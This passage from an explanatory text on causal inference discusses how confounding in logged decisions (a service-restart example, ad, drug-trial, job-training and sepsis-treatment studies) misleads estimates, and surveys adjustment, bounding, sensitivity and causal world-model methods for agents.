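In this example, the engineers' own choices fix 63% of faults and choosing by coin toss fixes 60%, so 180 random decisions lead to only about five fewer recoveries. If the shop then restarts the service after every fault, it will gain about 250 recoveries over the next 3,600 faults.

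The log has to mark which decisions were random. A model trained on all 3,600 records without this information would predict recovery in 58.6% of cases after a restart and 67.1% after waiting, so it would still recommend waiting. The simplest use of the randomised records is to set them aside for testing the model.

Smaller effects take far more data. To tell 60% from 55%, the shop would need about 1,530 cases per action, or 61,000 faults with 5% randomised. More detailed questions also take more data. The 90 cases per action give only an average over all faults, so to find out whether restarts also help when memory use is low, the shop would need a similar number of cases with low memory use. Comparing plans takes more data too, because each possible sequence of actions needs its own cases, and two actions over three steps make eight sequences.

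### Where randomising is unacceptable

Choosing between actions at random is hard to defend when someone has good reason to think one of them is worse. An engineer who recognises a severe fault knows that waiting will probably fail, and she shouldn't have to wait because of a coin toss. Medical researchers hold clinical trials to a similar standard, called equipoise, under which experts should be uncertain which treatment is better.

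Another reason to refuse an experiment is that it could do irreversible harm. The shop can risk ten more minutes of downtime, but not a random deletion of its order database. A hospital likewise can't run an experiment that withholds a treatment known to save lives. The people affected by an experiment may also have a right to refuse it, whatever its expected benefit.

Experimenters can often randomise a safer choice. The shop could vary whether it restarts after two minutes or five, or limit the coin toss to hours with few customers. It could also let engineers veto a random decision, as long as it logs the original draw and the analyst groups cases by that draw. Each option limits what the shop can learn, though. For example, results from quiet hours may not apply to a busy afternoon.

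A small experiment can also miss the most serious harm. If one restart in a hundred loses all open orders, a trial of 90 restarts has a 40% chance of including no such loss. A guardrail against these losses needs evidence from another source, such as deliberate tests on a copy of the service.

### Learning to experiment from records

Some results seem to show that a system can learn about cause from passive records. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained an agent purely by imitation. Each episode had five variables, A to E, with a new set of causal links between them. An expert first changed each variable in turn to see what it affected. The expert then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best variable to change.

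In the training episodes, D never affected E, even indirectly. In the test episodes, D was the strongest influence on E or lay on the strongest path to it. The agent carried out the experiments itself, discovered the new link and earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the expert's strategy better than they matched simpler rules, including two based on correlations. In a larger version with ten variables, the agent also learned to experiment only on the five marked as relevant, even for combinations it had never seen.

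Lampinen and colleagues got a similar result with Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. Chinchilla had to find out by experiment whether colour, shape or texture determined the reward. After four worked examples in which only two of these features ever determined the reward, it could also succeed when the third did, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

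The result requires records that contain experiments and their results, and an agent that can experiment when it is used. The expert changed the variables in a fixed order from a random starting point, so no hidden knowledge of the links guided these choices. This part of the log is therefore free of confounding. In follow-up tests, the agent had to intervene because watching the variables wasn't enough.

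Such records can teach the agent a method for finding out what its actions do. If the shop had records of engineers systematically testing many different services, an agent might learn how to test a new one. The restart log contains no such tests, and the method would not help an agent that has to decide without trying anything. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that confounding remains a challenge for passive learners, and that the causal structures they studied were small and had no feedback loops.

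### Must a competent agent have a causal model?

Two theorems concern what an agent must have learned if it performs well. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that if an agent makes good decisions after many different changes to its environment, those decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the causal relations among the variables that affect its reward.

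In a simplified example, an agent carries an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 50%. An experimenter makes it rain with probability q, tells the agent so, and otherwise leaves the weather alone. If the agent starts carrying the umbrella at q = 0.2, the natural chance of rain r must satisfy 0.2 + 0.8r = 0.5, so r is 37.5%. The proof recovers the whole causal model from many such switching points.

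The theorem has demanding premises:

- The agent makes a single decision, which affects its reward but not the environment. Carrying an umbrella qualifies, but restarting a service doesn't.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves, and whoever reconstructs the model knows how the agent's reward is calculated.
- The agent decides optimally after every change in a large family, which includes setting any variable to a fixed value, shifting it, or doing either with some probability. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the reconstructed model is approximate.

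The theorem also has rare exceptions, such as a variable that changes how much the reward varies but not its average.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a similar result for agents that can pursue many different goals, and gives an algorithm for recovering the environment's transition probabilities from such an agent's behaviour. It deals with actions that change the environment, so it is closer to the restart problem. The result depends on goals that require looking ahead, because an agent that only maximises its immediate reward can be optimal without learning the transition probabilities.

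Both theorems assume an agent that already performs well, and neither implies that training on a log will produce one. Richens and Everitt conclude that an agent can adapt to certain changes only if its training data are enough to identify the causal relations involved. The shop's log is not enough, because the hypothetical second shop, where waiting is better, would produce the same log. An agent trained on the log alone therefore cannot be relied on to choose well in both shops.

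## How far do estimates from records miss those from experiments?

The error in an estimate from records can be a few percent of the true effect or several times its size. Researchers measure this error by using ordinary records to estimate an effect that a randomised experiment has already measured, then comparing the two results. They have done this for advertisements, medicines and job training, among other things.

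### Advertising on Facebook

In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) used 663 randomised experiments that advertisers ran on Facebook between November 2019 and March 2020. The median experiment lasted 30 days and involved about 7.3 million users. To imitate an advertiser without an experiment, the researchers set the control groups aside. Within each test group, they compared the users who saw the ad with those who happened not to.

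They adjusted for differences between these users with more than 5,000 facts about each one, including age, interests, earlier dealings with the advertiser and Facebook's own forecast of how likely the user was to respond. One method, double machine learning, predicts both who will see the ad and who will respond. The other, matching, compares users who were about equally likely to see it. These are the median lifts, meaning the percentage by which an ad raised the rate of each outcome among the people who saw it:

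| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early step, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle step, such as adding an item to the basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final step, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

By these medians, even the better method made the ads look three to five times as effective as they were. The experiments contain about 7.9 billion user records, so too little data can't be the reason.

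Gordon and colleagues call this more of a "data problem" than a "model problem". Each time Facebook has space for an ad, an auction decides which one the user sees. To correct for that selection, an analyst would need to know how likely the ad was to enter the auction, win it and appear on the screen. Platforms typically don't keep the details of each auction, partly because they would take up an immense amount of storage. Gordon and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Tunuguntla, who built his own bidding system, kept the data on every bid request, and recovered the effect an experiment had found. This supports their diagnosis, although it is a single case.

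The errors were smaller for campaigns aimed at a broad audience than for those aimed at people who had probably dealt with the advertiser before. Many people in the second group would have bought the product anyway.

### Drug trials repeated with insurance claims

Medical researchers have had more success. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) describes the RCT-DUPLICATE project, in which a team tried to reproduce 32 drug trials using three US insurance databases. For each trial, the team followed insured patients who met the trial's entry criteria and were starting one of the drugs being compared. It matched the two groups on more than 100 characteristics, and it registered every study plan before looking at the outcomes.

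For LEADER, a trial of a diabetes drug, adjustment brought the estimate from insurance claims close to the trial result. In the trial, the rate of heart attacks and similar events with the drug was 0.87 times the rate without it. The claims gave a ratio of 0.57 before adjustment, which made the drug look far more protective than it is, and 0.82 after. The adjusted estimate was much further off for IMPACT, a trial of treatments for chronic lung disease. The trial found a ratio of 0.85, a benefit, while the adjusted claims gave 1.13, an apparent harm.

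A larger review by a different team, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, covers 106 such pairs from 49 studies. This table shows how well the estimates from records agreed with the trials:

| Comparison | Correlation | Estimates inside the trial's 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| RCT-DUPLICATE, all trials | 0.82 | 66% |
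| RCT-DUPLICATE, 16 close emulations | 0.93 | 88% |
| RCT-DUPLICATE, the other 16 | 0.53 | 50% |
| 2026 review, all 106 pairs | 0.58 | 69% |
| 2026 review, 62 close emulations | 0.83 | 79% |

An emulation is close if the records capture the trial's treatments, comparison group and outcome well, and ordinary care can reproduce all the trial's features. In *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials*, Heyard and colleagues looked for the features that mattered most in RCT-DUPLICATE. According to the 2026 review, three of them explained much of the disagreement: treatment that began in hospital, where claims data don't show it; patients who had to stop an existing medicine when they entered the trial; and drugs that took a long time to work.

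These figures are probably better than an analyst should expect elsewhere. Wang and Schneeweiss chose trials that seemed possible to reproduce, and they separated the close emulations from the rest after seeing the results. The results of 30 of the 32 trials were also public before the team began. The other two trials were still running, and the team's estimates for both later fell within the trials' confidence intervals.

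Estimates from records can be close to those from trials on average but far off in individual cases. Across the 106 pairs, the estimates from records were on average only 3% below those from the trials, a difference that could be due to chance. But about 40% of the individual estimates were off by 20% or more. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies*, an analysis of 29 earlier reviews, found the same pattern, with a small typical difference but "extreme" differences in 43.2% of comparisons.

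### Job training

The best-known comparison of this kind, and one of the oldest, is the economist Robert LaLonde's 1986 study of the National Supported Work demonstration, an American programme that gave job training to randomly chosen applicants. He replaced the experiment's control group with people from national surveys and applied the standard statistical methods of the time. He concluded that evaluations done this way "may contain large and unknown biases".

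Later methods came much closer on the same data. *A Python Library For Empirical Calibration* (2019) repeats a 2012 analysis by Hainmueller, which weights 15,992 survey respondents so that as a group they resemble the 185 trainees on 52 measures. The estimated gain in yearly earnings from training is $1,571, compared with $1,794 in the experiment.

This success is less convincing than it appears. The experiment's 95% confidence interval runs from $479 to $3,110, so estimates that differ by a factor of six would all count as agreeing with it. Analysts have also known the experimental result since 1986, which makes it hard to tell a better method from one that happens to suit this dataset. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (2024), a review of the research that followed LaLonde, finds that methods without an experiment can sometimes reproduce experimental results, and that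 researchers now have better tools for judging when they can.

### Treatment policies learned from hospital records

The studies so far estimate the effect of one decision, but an agent usually has to make a series of them. Hospital records show how badly a system could go wrong if it based its decisions on what usually happened.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes records in which pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, so they treated these patients more aggressively, often in intensive care. A model trained on the records therefore predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. The prediction was accurate under the existing care, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the treatment that lowered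 their risk.

The AI Clinician goes further and recommends treatments. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues introduced the system in 2018 and explain it in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). It learned from intensive care records how to treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with fluids and with drugs that raise blood pressure. According to *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), it sorts patients' conditions into 750 states and considers 25 treatments in each. It recommends the treatment with the highest estimated value, which depends on how many patients survive.

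Komorowski and colleagues reported that these choices had a higher estimated value than the doctors' own. The estimate came from off-policy evaluation, which uses old records to predict how well a policy that nobody followed would have worked. A common version gives extra weight to patients whose doctors happened to follow the policy's recommendations. Such patients become scarcer as the number of decisions grows. If doctors picked the recommended treatment half the time at each of ten decisions, only about one patient in a thousand would have received the whole recommended course.

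A few patients can then decide the result. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) presents a successor, AI Clinician II, which scored better than both the doctors and the original system on three such estimates. For one of these, the researchers allowed a single patient's record to have a weight of up to ten billion.

*How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) describes another criticism, published in 2019. Many of the sickest patients die whatever their doctors do, so the common treatments for them have low estimated values. A rare treatment may look better because a handful of patients who received it survived by chance, and an algorithm that picks the treatment with the highest estimated value may then recommend something dangerous.

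Grouping patients into 750 states is another weakness. If doctors responded to differences between patients in the same state, those differences are confounders that reweighting the records by state doesn't remove.

*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* noted that, as of 2023, there was no concrete evidence that any such model improves patient outcomes. *Medical world models in healthcare* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system in which a language model proposes a sepsis treatment, a learned world model simulates the result, and the language model revises its proposal. The system's reported gains are also estimates from old records.

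### Medical world models

Fan and colleagues searched the literature in July 2026 and found, among 1,455 records, 14 studies that met their strict definition of a medical world model with an empirical test. Most of the research they describe uses past records, covers a single task or has not reached patients. They say that claims about which treatment is better still rest on partly simulated data, off-policy estimates, or simulators that themselves need validation.

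One model that researchers have compared with trials is HealthFormer, which Lutsker, Sapir and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology*, trained on 667 kinds of measurement from more than 15,000 people. To simulate a trial, they created artificial patients who resembled the trial's participants, added the treatment to each patient's record, and had the model predict what would follow. They did this for 41 combinations of treatment and outcome from published trials. The predicted average fell within the published 95% confidence interval in 30 of them. These are some of the hits and misses:

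| Treatment and measure | Predicted reduction | Reduction in the trials |
|---|---|---|
| Amlodipine, blood pressure | 7.9% | 7.5% |
| Ezetimibe, LDL cholesterol | 18.1% | 18.6% |
| Rosuvastatin, LDL cholesterol | 24.7% | 46% |
| Ramipril, blood pressure | 10.1% | 2.4% |
| Empagliflozin, blood pressure | 9.8% | 3.1% |

The model also got the direction of change right in all 41 cases, but most of the treatments are well established, so a simple rule that every treatment helps would probably have done nearly as well. The figures are changes from the start of treatment, so they may include improvement that would have happened without it.

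HealthFormer underestimated the effect of rosuvastatin, partly because its records don't distinguish moderate from intensive statin treatment. Lutsker and colleagues suggest that its estimates for drugs such as empagliflozin, a diabetes drug that lowers blood pressure slightly, may include other improvements that happened at the same time.

Lutsker and colleagues also tested HealthFormer on 200 people in a nutrition trial, where predicted and actual six-month changes in diastolic blood pressure had a correlation of 0.78. But the model had data collected during those six months, and it predicted results only under the diet advice that people received. The test is therefore weak evidence of what other advice would have done. They don't claim that the model identifies causal effects.

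Estimates from records can be far off even where there are no such trials to compare them with, as with one model of a health advertising campaign. Its developers fitted it to the records of 147,173 patients. When they simulated stopping all further advertising, the predicted share of patients who took up the product rose from 31% to 89%. According to Fan and colleagues, the developers attributed the rise to how patients had come to see the campaign, rather than to any effect of the advertising.

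World models have done better at guiding medical instruments. One system that helps an operator find a view of the carotid artery with an ultrasound probe succeeded in 86% of tests on recorded scans and 83% of attempts on new volunteers. A probe movement is easy to define, and its result is visible within seconds.

### What carries over to logs of software agents

Facebook's missing auction details are a real example of the gap described earlier, where software chooses the actions but the log omits some of the software's input.

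When people choose the actions, a log can at least record what they looked at. Fan and colleagues cite a study of 272 common laboratory tests in two hospitals. For 86% of the tests, just the fact that a doctor had ordered the test was associated with the patient's survival. In the shop, the commands that an engineer ran before a restart may likewise indicate how serious she thought the fault was. A model given these commands has a better chance of telling severe faults from minor ones, though the commands won't reflect everything she knew.

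A log must record exactly what each action was and also include cases in which that action occurs on its own. Fan and colleagues describe an audit of 945,707 patient-hours of intensive care, which found that some parts of a treatment never occur separately. If the shop's engineers always restart the service when they return to an earlier release, the shop's log can't show what either step does alone.

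An analyst who starts counting at the wrong time can be misled even when the choice of action is random. Suppose 30 of 100 faults clear within ten minutes, before anyone acts. The engineers toss a coin for each of the other 70, restarting the service in 35 cases and waiting in 35. Restarting has no effect, and 14 faults in each group clear within the hour. If the analyst counts every fault without a restart as a wait, waiting appears to work in 44 of 65 cases, or 68%, compared with 40% for restarting. Counting only the 70 faults that were still open at the coin toss gives 40% for both.

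Medical researchers have made the same mistake with real patients. Wang and colleagues describe a Swedish study that reproduced IDEAL, a trial of when to begin dialysis. The study's result agreed with the trial when the analysis used a common starting point for all patients. Traditional analyses that mishandled the timing reversed that result.

None of these studies used logs of software agents, so the shop can't learn the size of its own error from them. It can't get a correction factor from them either, because the errors vary too much. The Facebook estimates were much too high, the drug estimates were close to the trials on average, and the shop's log makes a useful restart look harmful. The shop could measure its own error for restarts with the randomised restarts described earlier, but other actions would need their own tests.

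## What can be recovered when a confounder is suspected?

The shop can recover the true effect of a restart from its log if the log includes certain extra facts. Otherwise, it can calculate a range that must contain the effect, avoid actions whose value depends heavily on the hidden factor, or run a few experiments.

*Identification* means showing that, under stated assumptions, the available data are enough to compute a causal quantity. The assumptions usually take the form of a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect.

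### Recording the confounder

The most direct remedy is for the engineers to write down how severe each fault looks before they act. An analyst can then use *back-door adjustment*, which is the earlier formula for the interventional prediction with severity as u:

p(s′ | s, do(a)) = Σᵤ p(u | s) · p(s′ | s, a, u)

Backdoor adjustment means calculating the recovery rate separately for minor and severe faults, then weighting each rate by that kind's share of all faults. This gives the true rates, which are 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70 for restarting and 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50 for waiting. The name refers to the path that the adjustment blocks, which leads in the diagram from the action back to severity and from there to recovery.

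*Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (Gasse, Grasset and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a door with two buttons and a light. The light is red 60% of the time and green otherwise. Button A opens the door when the light is red, and button B opens it when the light is green. A colour-blind agent should press A, which works 60% of the time. Suppose the agent first watches somebody who sees colours and presses A for 90% of red lights and 40% of green ones. In those records, A opens the door 77% of the time and B 80%, so B looks slightly better. If the records include the colour of the light, adjusting for it gives the correct 60% for A and 40% for B.

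Once severity is recorded, back-door adjustment works only if no other confounder remains unseen and the logged data cover every action for each kind of fault.

Adjusting for a rough record of the confounder may not be enough to identify the better action. Suppose the engineers' severity label is wrong for one fault in five, regardless of whether they then restart or wait. Waiting is really 20 points worse than restarting, but without adjustment it appears 10 points better. Adjusting for the label gives recovery rates of 61% for restarting and 63% for waiting. This removes only about 8 of the 30 points of error, so waiting still appears better.

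### Recording an intermediate step

Sometimes nobody can record the confounder, but the log shows the step through which the action works. Suppose a restart helps only by freeing memory, and the log shows whether memory use dropped within a minute (m). *Front-door adjustment* then gives the effect. For cases in the same state:

p(s′ | do(a)) = Σₘ p(m | a) · Σₐ′ p(a′) · p(s′ | m, a′)

The first factor is how often the action frees memory. The inner sum estimates how often the service recovers when memory is or isn't freed. It averages over the actions a′ that the engineers took, because their choice carries information about severity.

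In one version of the restart example, memory use drops after 75% of restarts and 25% of waits, regardless of severity. The log then shows these recovery rates:

| | After a restart | After waiting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory freed | 71% | 89% | 80% |
| Memory not freed | 19% | 61% | 40% |

The analyst gets the right results without knowing the severity of any fault: 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70% for restarting, and 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50% for waiting.

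The formula fails if the action works in any way other than by freeing memory. For example, if restarts helped only by resetting stuck connections, and memory dropped equally often after both actions, the formula would return no effect. It also fails if severity influences whether memory is freed.

Both adjustments follow from the do-calculus, three rules by the computer scientist Judea Pearl for rewriting expressions that contain do(a). If the rules can remove do(a) from an expression, an analyst can compute the expression's value from records. Gasse and colleagues note that the rules are complete, so if the rules can't remove do(a) for a given diagram, no other method can without further assumptions.

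### Instruments and proxies

An *instrument* changes how often people take an action but has no other connection with the outcome. Two engineers who work alternate days might provide one. One of them restarts the service after 60% of faults, and it recovers in 65% of cases on her days. Her colleague restarts it after 40%, and it recovers in 61%. The estimated effect of a restart is the difference in recovery divided by the difference in restarts:

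(0.65 − 0.61) / (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.20

This is correct if the first engineer's restart rate is 20 points higher for both minor and severe faults. If her restart rate differed only for severe faults, the estimate would be 30 points, the effect on severe faults alone. The method fails if she is also better at fixing faults in other ways. Because of the division, each extra point of recovery from her other skills would add five points to the estimate.

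A *proxy* is an imperfect sign of the hidden factor, such as the unreliable severity label. If the analyst knows how often the label is wrong, they can correct for the errors and recover the true rates. If two or more proxies err independently, the analyst can sometimes estimate the error rates from the proxies themselves.

*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* combines instruments and proxies from several logs when no single log is enough. It also uses negative controls: variables that the hidden factor affects but the action doesn't, or variables that don't themselves affect the outcome. The method requires assumptions about which mechanisms are the same everywhere, and proxies that carry enough information about the hidden factor.

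### Bounds without assumptions about the confounder

With no extra records, the shop can still set limits on the effect. The engineers restarted the service after half of all faults, and 58% of those cases recovered, so 29% of all faults are known to recover after a restart. For the other half, nobody knows what a restart would have done. It might have failed every time or worked every time, so the recovery rate if every fault led to a restart lies between 29% and 79%. In general:

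π(a) · p(s′ | a) ≤ p(s′ | do(a)) ≤ π(a) · p(s′ | a) + 1 − π(a)

For waiting, the range is 34% to 84%, so restarting could be from 55 points worse than waiting to 45 points better. With two actions, the range for the difference is always 100 points wide and always includes zero, so we can never tell from the log alone which action is better.

The limits on a single action can still be useful if people take it often. If the engineers restarted after 90% of faults, the range for restarting would be only 10 points wide. It is much harder to get a narrow range for a sequence of actions. Gasse and colleagues prove a multi-step version of the formula, in which the width is one minus the probability that the behaviour policy takes the whole sequence. For three actions that each had a 50% chance, the range is 87.5 points wide.

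*Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* uses only the upper limit, to help a new agent learn by trial and error. The limit on the total reward obtainable from state s is:

V̄(s) = maxₐ [ π(a|s) · (r(s,a) + γ · E[V̄(s′)]) + (1 − π(a|s)) · (b + γ · max V̄) ]

Here r is the average logged reward, γ reduces the weight of later rewards, and b is the largest possible reward. The formula uses the log for the share of cases in which the demonstrator took action a, and assumes the best possible result for the rest. If the shop makes one decision per fault and recovery has a reward of 1, the limit is 0.84.

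While the agent practises, it receives extra reward for moving to states with a higher limit. A loose limit can slow learning, but the form of the extra reward prevents it from changing which policy is best. In simulated robot tasks with hidden sensor readings, this method outperformed training without extra rewards and two methods that ignored confounding. The practical version approximates both maxima, so its limit may sometimes be too low.

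### Limiting how strong the confounder can be

*Sensitivity analysis* narrows the range by assuming that the hidden factor has only a limited influence on the choice of action. Suppose that for any kind of fault, the chance that the engineers take action a is at most c. Then:

π(a) · p(s′ | a) / c ≤ p(s′ | do(a)) ≤ 1 − π(a) · (1 − p(s′ | a)) / c

Setting c = 1 gives the earlier bounds. A minimum chance can narrow the range further, and the table uses both limits:

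| Chance of a restart, for any kind of fault | Recovery if always restarted | Recovery if never restarted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 100% | 29% to 79% | 34% to 84% | −55 to +45 points |
| 20% to 80% | 36% to 74% | 43% to 80% | −44 to +31 points |
| 40% to 60% | 48% to 65% | 60% to 73% | −25 to +5 points |
| Always 50% | 58% | 68% | −10 points |

The second row matches the engineers' actual behaviour, and its range includes the true difference of +20 points. An analyst who made the assumption in the last row would get the wrong answer with no warning.

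The same calculation shows how weak a confounder can be and still make restarts look harmful. Suppose the engineers restart 57% of severe faults and 43% of minor ones, and restarts have no effect. If 26% of severe faults and all minor ones recover, the log will again show 58% recovery after a restart and 68% after waiting.

The log can't show how strong a hidden factor is, so somebody has to argue for a limit on its strength. The strength of recorded factors gives some guidance in choosing that limit. Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023), in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, measure strength by a ratio, Γ, which is the highest probability of an action divided by its lowest when only the hidden factor changes. For the shop's engineers, Γ is 0.8/0.2 = 4. For recorded factors in a set of intensive care records, Γ was about 3 for whether a patient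 had had surgery, 8 for weight and 48 for age. Limits strict enough to settle a decision may therefore be hard to defend. Pace and colleagues add that the bounds from such analyses are often wide and poorly suited to long sequences of decisions.

### Measuring disagreement among possible worlds

Comparing the models in an ordinary ensemble can't reveal confounding, because with enough data they will all predict the log's 58% and 68%.

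Pace and colleagues instead train models that explain the log in different ways. They call each explanation a compatible world. It consists of a hidden factor, a behaviour policy that may depend on this factor, and outcomes that may depend on it too. These three worlds all produce the shop's log:

| World | Recovery if always restarted | Recovery if never restarted |
|---|---|---|
| All faults are alike | 58% | 68% |
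| Engineers restart 80% of severe faults and 20% of minor ones | 70% | 50% |
| Engineers restart 57% of severe faults and 43% of minor ones, with no effect | 63% | 63% |

The variation between such worlds is a third kind of uncertainty, which Pace and colleagues call *delphic*. They split the total variance in an action's estimated value Q into three parts, where w is the world and θ the model's weights:

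Var(Q) = E[Var(Q | θ, w)] + E[Var(E[Q | θ, w] | w)] + Var(E[Q | w])

The first part comes from chance in the environment. The second is epistemic uncertainty, measured by comparing models within one world. The third is delphic uncertainty, which remains even with unlimited data and a deterministic environment.

To train one world, a network reads a whole episode and infers a distribution over the hidden factor. Other networks use samples of this factor to predict both the logged actions and their value. Training several worlds with different architectures and different starting assumptions gives several estimates for each action. The learning algorithm then lowers the value of actions on which the worlds disagree:

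Q′ = Q − λ · Var(Q across worlds)

In the shop, the variance across the three worlds is 0.0024 for restarting and 0.0058 for waiting. Starting from the log's 58% and 68%, the algorithm switches to restarting only if λ is above about 30. The penalty steers the agent away from uncertain actions but doesn't estimate their true effects. It can also miss a problem if training happens to produce worlds that are too similar.

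Pace and colleagues first tested the method on simulated sepsis patients. The simulated doctors knew which patients had diabetes, but the log didn't record it. Delphic uncertainty grew with the strength of the confounding and didn't shrink with more data. It was highest for drugs that raise blood pressure, the only treatment whose effect depended on diabetes in this simulation. The agent with the delphic penalty outperformed the alternatives, especially when confounding was strong.

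They then used records of more than 33,000 intensive care stays and created confounders by deleting variables that doctors had seen. This table compares the delphic method with the algorithm it extends, conservative Q-learning, and with imitation of the doctors. Higher scores are better, and the margins of error are about one point:

| Deleted variables | Γ | Imitation | Conservative Q-learning | With delphic penalty |
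|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 | about 200 | 59.6 | 59.3 | 62.2 |
| Age | 48.2 | 64.7 | 64.4 | 66.5 |
| Neurological diagnosis | 29.1 | 61.8 | 59.6 | 65.7 |
| Surgical status | 3.2 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 66.8 |
| None | 1 | 65.4 | 68.2 | 67.6 |

The penalty helped when the confounding was strong and made little difference when it was weak. It didn't make up for the missing information. With all 14 variables deleted, the best score was 6 points below what conservative Q-learning achieved with none deleted.

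The scores are off-policy estimates, with the weaknesses described earlier. They correct for the deleted variables, but not for anything the hospital never recorded. Six clinicians also compared the recommended treatments without knowing which method produced them, and their judgements supported the results.

### Adding a few experiments to a large log

A small number of randomised cases can narrow the range of possible explanations. Simply pooling them with the log doesn't work, because the confounded records outnumber them. Gasse and colleagues fit one model to both sources and tell it which records come from experiments. For a single decision with a hidden factor z, the model describes the two sources like this:

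Log: p(a, o′) = Σ_z p(z) · p(a | z) · p(o′ | z, a)

Experiments: p(o′ | do(a)) = Σ_z p(z) · p(o′ | z, a)

The two formulas share p(z) and p(o′|z,a), which describe the environment. Only p(a|z), which describes how the demonstrator chooses actions, is specific to the log. Training fits the shared parts to both the log and the experiments, so each source rules out some explanations of the other.

In the door example, a large log implies that A opens the door between 54% and 84% of the time, and B between 24% and 94%. Suppose the colour-blind agent tries each button ten times and each opens the door five times. The experiments alone would put both buttons at 50%, but the log rules out anything below 54% for A, so the combined estimate correctly favours A.

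Gasse and colleagues tested the method on the door problem and on the standard tiger problem, in which an agent listens for a tiger before deciding which of two doors to open. They used 512 logged samples and a growing number of experiments. The combined model became accurate with fewer experiments than a model trained only on experiments or one trained on a simple mixture of the two sources. The main exception was the door problem with only one or two experiments, where the model trained only on experiments happened to start from favourable settings. The combined model also did at least as well as the alternatives when the demonstrator was perfect, always wrong or random.

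The method assumes that the environment is the same in both sources and that the model allows for enough hidden states. Both test problems are small enough to model with tables of probabilities. Finding a suitable hidden factor would be much harder with a network that predicts text or images.

The log would help the shop most at the beginning. If nine of the first ten randomised restarts worked, the log would lower the estimate from 90% to 79%. After 90 randomised restarts, the estimate would probably be close to 70%, well inside the log's limits, so the log would add almost nothing about the average effect.

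### Does causal structure in the model help?

Some researchers build cause and effect into the world model. The model learns a graph of which variables affect which and treats an action as setting one variable from outside. Two papers from October 2026 test whether such models help agents.

In *Outcome-Aware Agents*, Madapathi (2026) generated seven artificial systems with 10 or 20 variables. The models were trained on data from 10,000 steps. Half of the time, a randomly chosen variable was set to a random value. A planner then used each model to simulate six possible actions three steps ahead. It rejected any action predicted to push a safety variable past its limit, and took no action if it rejected all six.

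The table shows the rate of safety violations on a scale where 0 matches a planner that uses the true system, and 1 matches a planner that assumes nothing will change:

| Model | 10 variables, one set | 10 variables, two set | 20 variables, one set | 20 variables, two set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graph over observed variables | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Causal graph over learned variables | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
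| Best model without a graph | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

The graph over observed variables helped most when an action set two variables at once, which never happened in training. A model that has learned each variable's causes separately can combine them in new ways. With 10 variables and only one set at a time, the graph's advantage was within the noise. The model with the graph made more accurate three-step predictions than the models without one in all 396 comparisons, and it found the exact graph in every 10-variable run.

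Using a graph over learned variables gave worse results than using no graph. The model applied each action to one of its internal variables, but nothing in training made that variable correspond to the one the action actually set.

Much of the benefit was also available without a graph. For the models in the last row, the planner overwrote the variables set by the action, then let the model predict the rest. This simple correction lowered the violation score of a Dreamer-style model from 0.49 to 0.38 in the 10-variable systems with one variable set.

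Madapathi withdrew an earlier version's claim that causal structure made agents 36 times safer. The causal model in that version had learned an empty graph, and the test, which used values outside the training range, required only direct effects. When Madapathi moved the values inside the range, the rival model's violation rate fell from 15.6% to 2.0%.

All the training actions were random, and the models received the whole state with some noise. The results therefore show that structure can help a model generalise, but they don't test whether structure removes confounding. The systems also had the same form as the causal model, which gave that model an advantage.

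In *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, Song and Cai (2027) varied the strength of a confounder in an artificial system. As they raised it from 0 to 1, the error of a model trained on observed sequences rose from 0.043 to 16.309. The error of a causal model that had been given the true causal structure stayed near 0.040. The test confirms that confounding does harm and that knowing the structure can prevent it, but it does not show that a model can learn the structure from a confounded log.

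Song and Cai's own method, Causal Compose, looks for links between parts of a system, such as payment and shipping, by recording what each part did and which changes followed elsewhere. It treats executed actions as evidence similar to interventions. An ordinary log doesn't justify this, because a hidden factor may have prompted the action. Song and Cai prove that the method will probably find all the true links with enough trials. The proof doesn't limit the number of false links, and the formal rule keeps a link after a single detected response. If two unrelated events matched by chance in 5% of trials, the rule would have a 92% chance of producing a false link over 50 trials.

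Song and Cai also gave language-model agents different kinds of world model. These are success rates on household tasks (ALFWorld) and on two sets of customer-service tasks (τ-bench):

| World model | ALFWorld | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 38.1% | 18.2% |
| Observed sequences | 37.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| True causal structure | 42.5% | 52.4% | 23.8% |
| Causal Compose | 49.6% | 54.9% | 39.1% |

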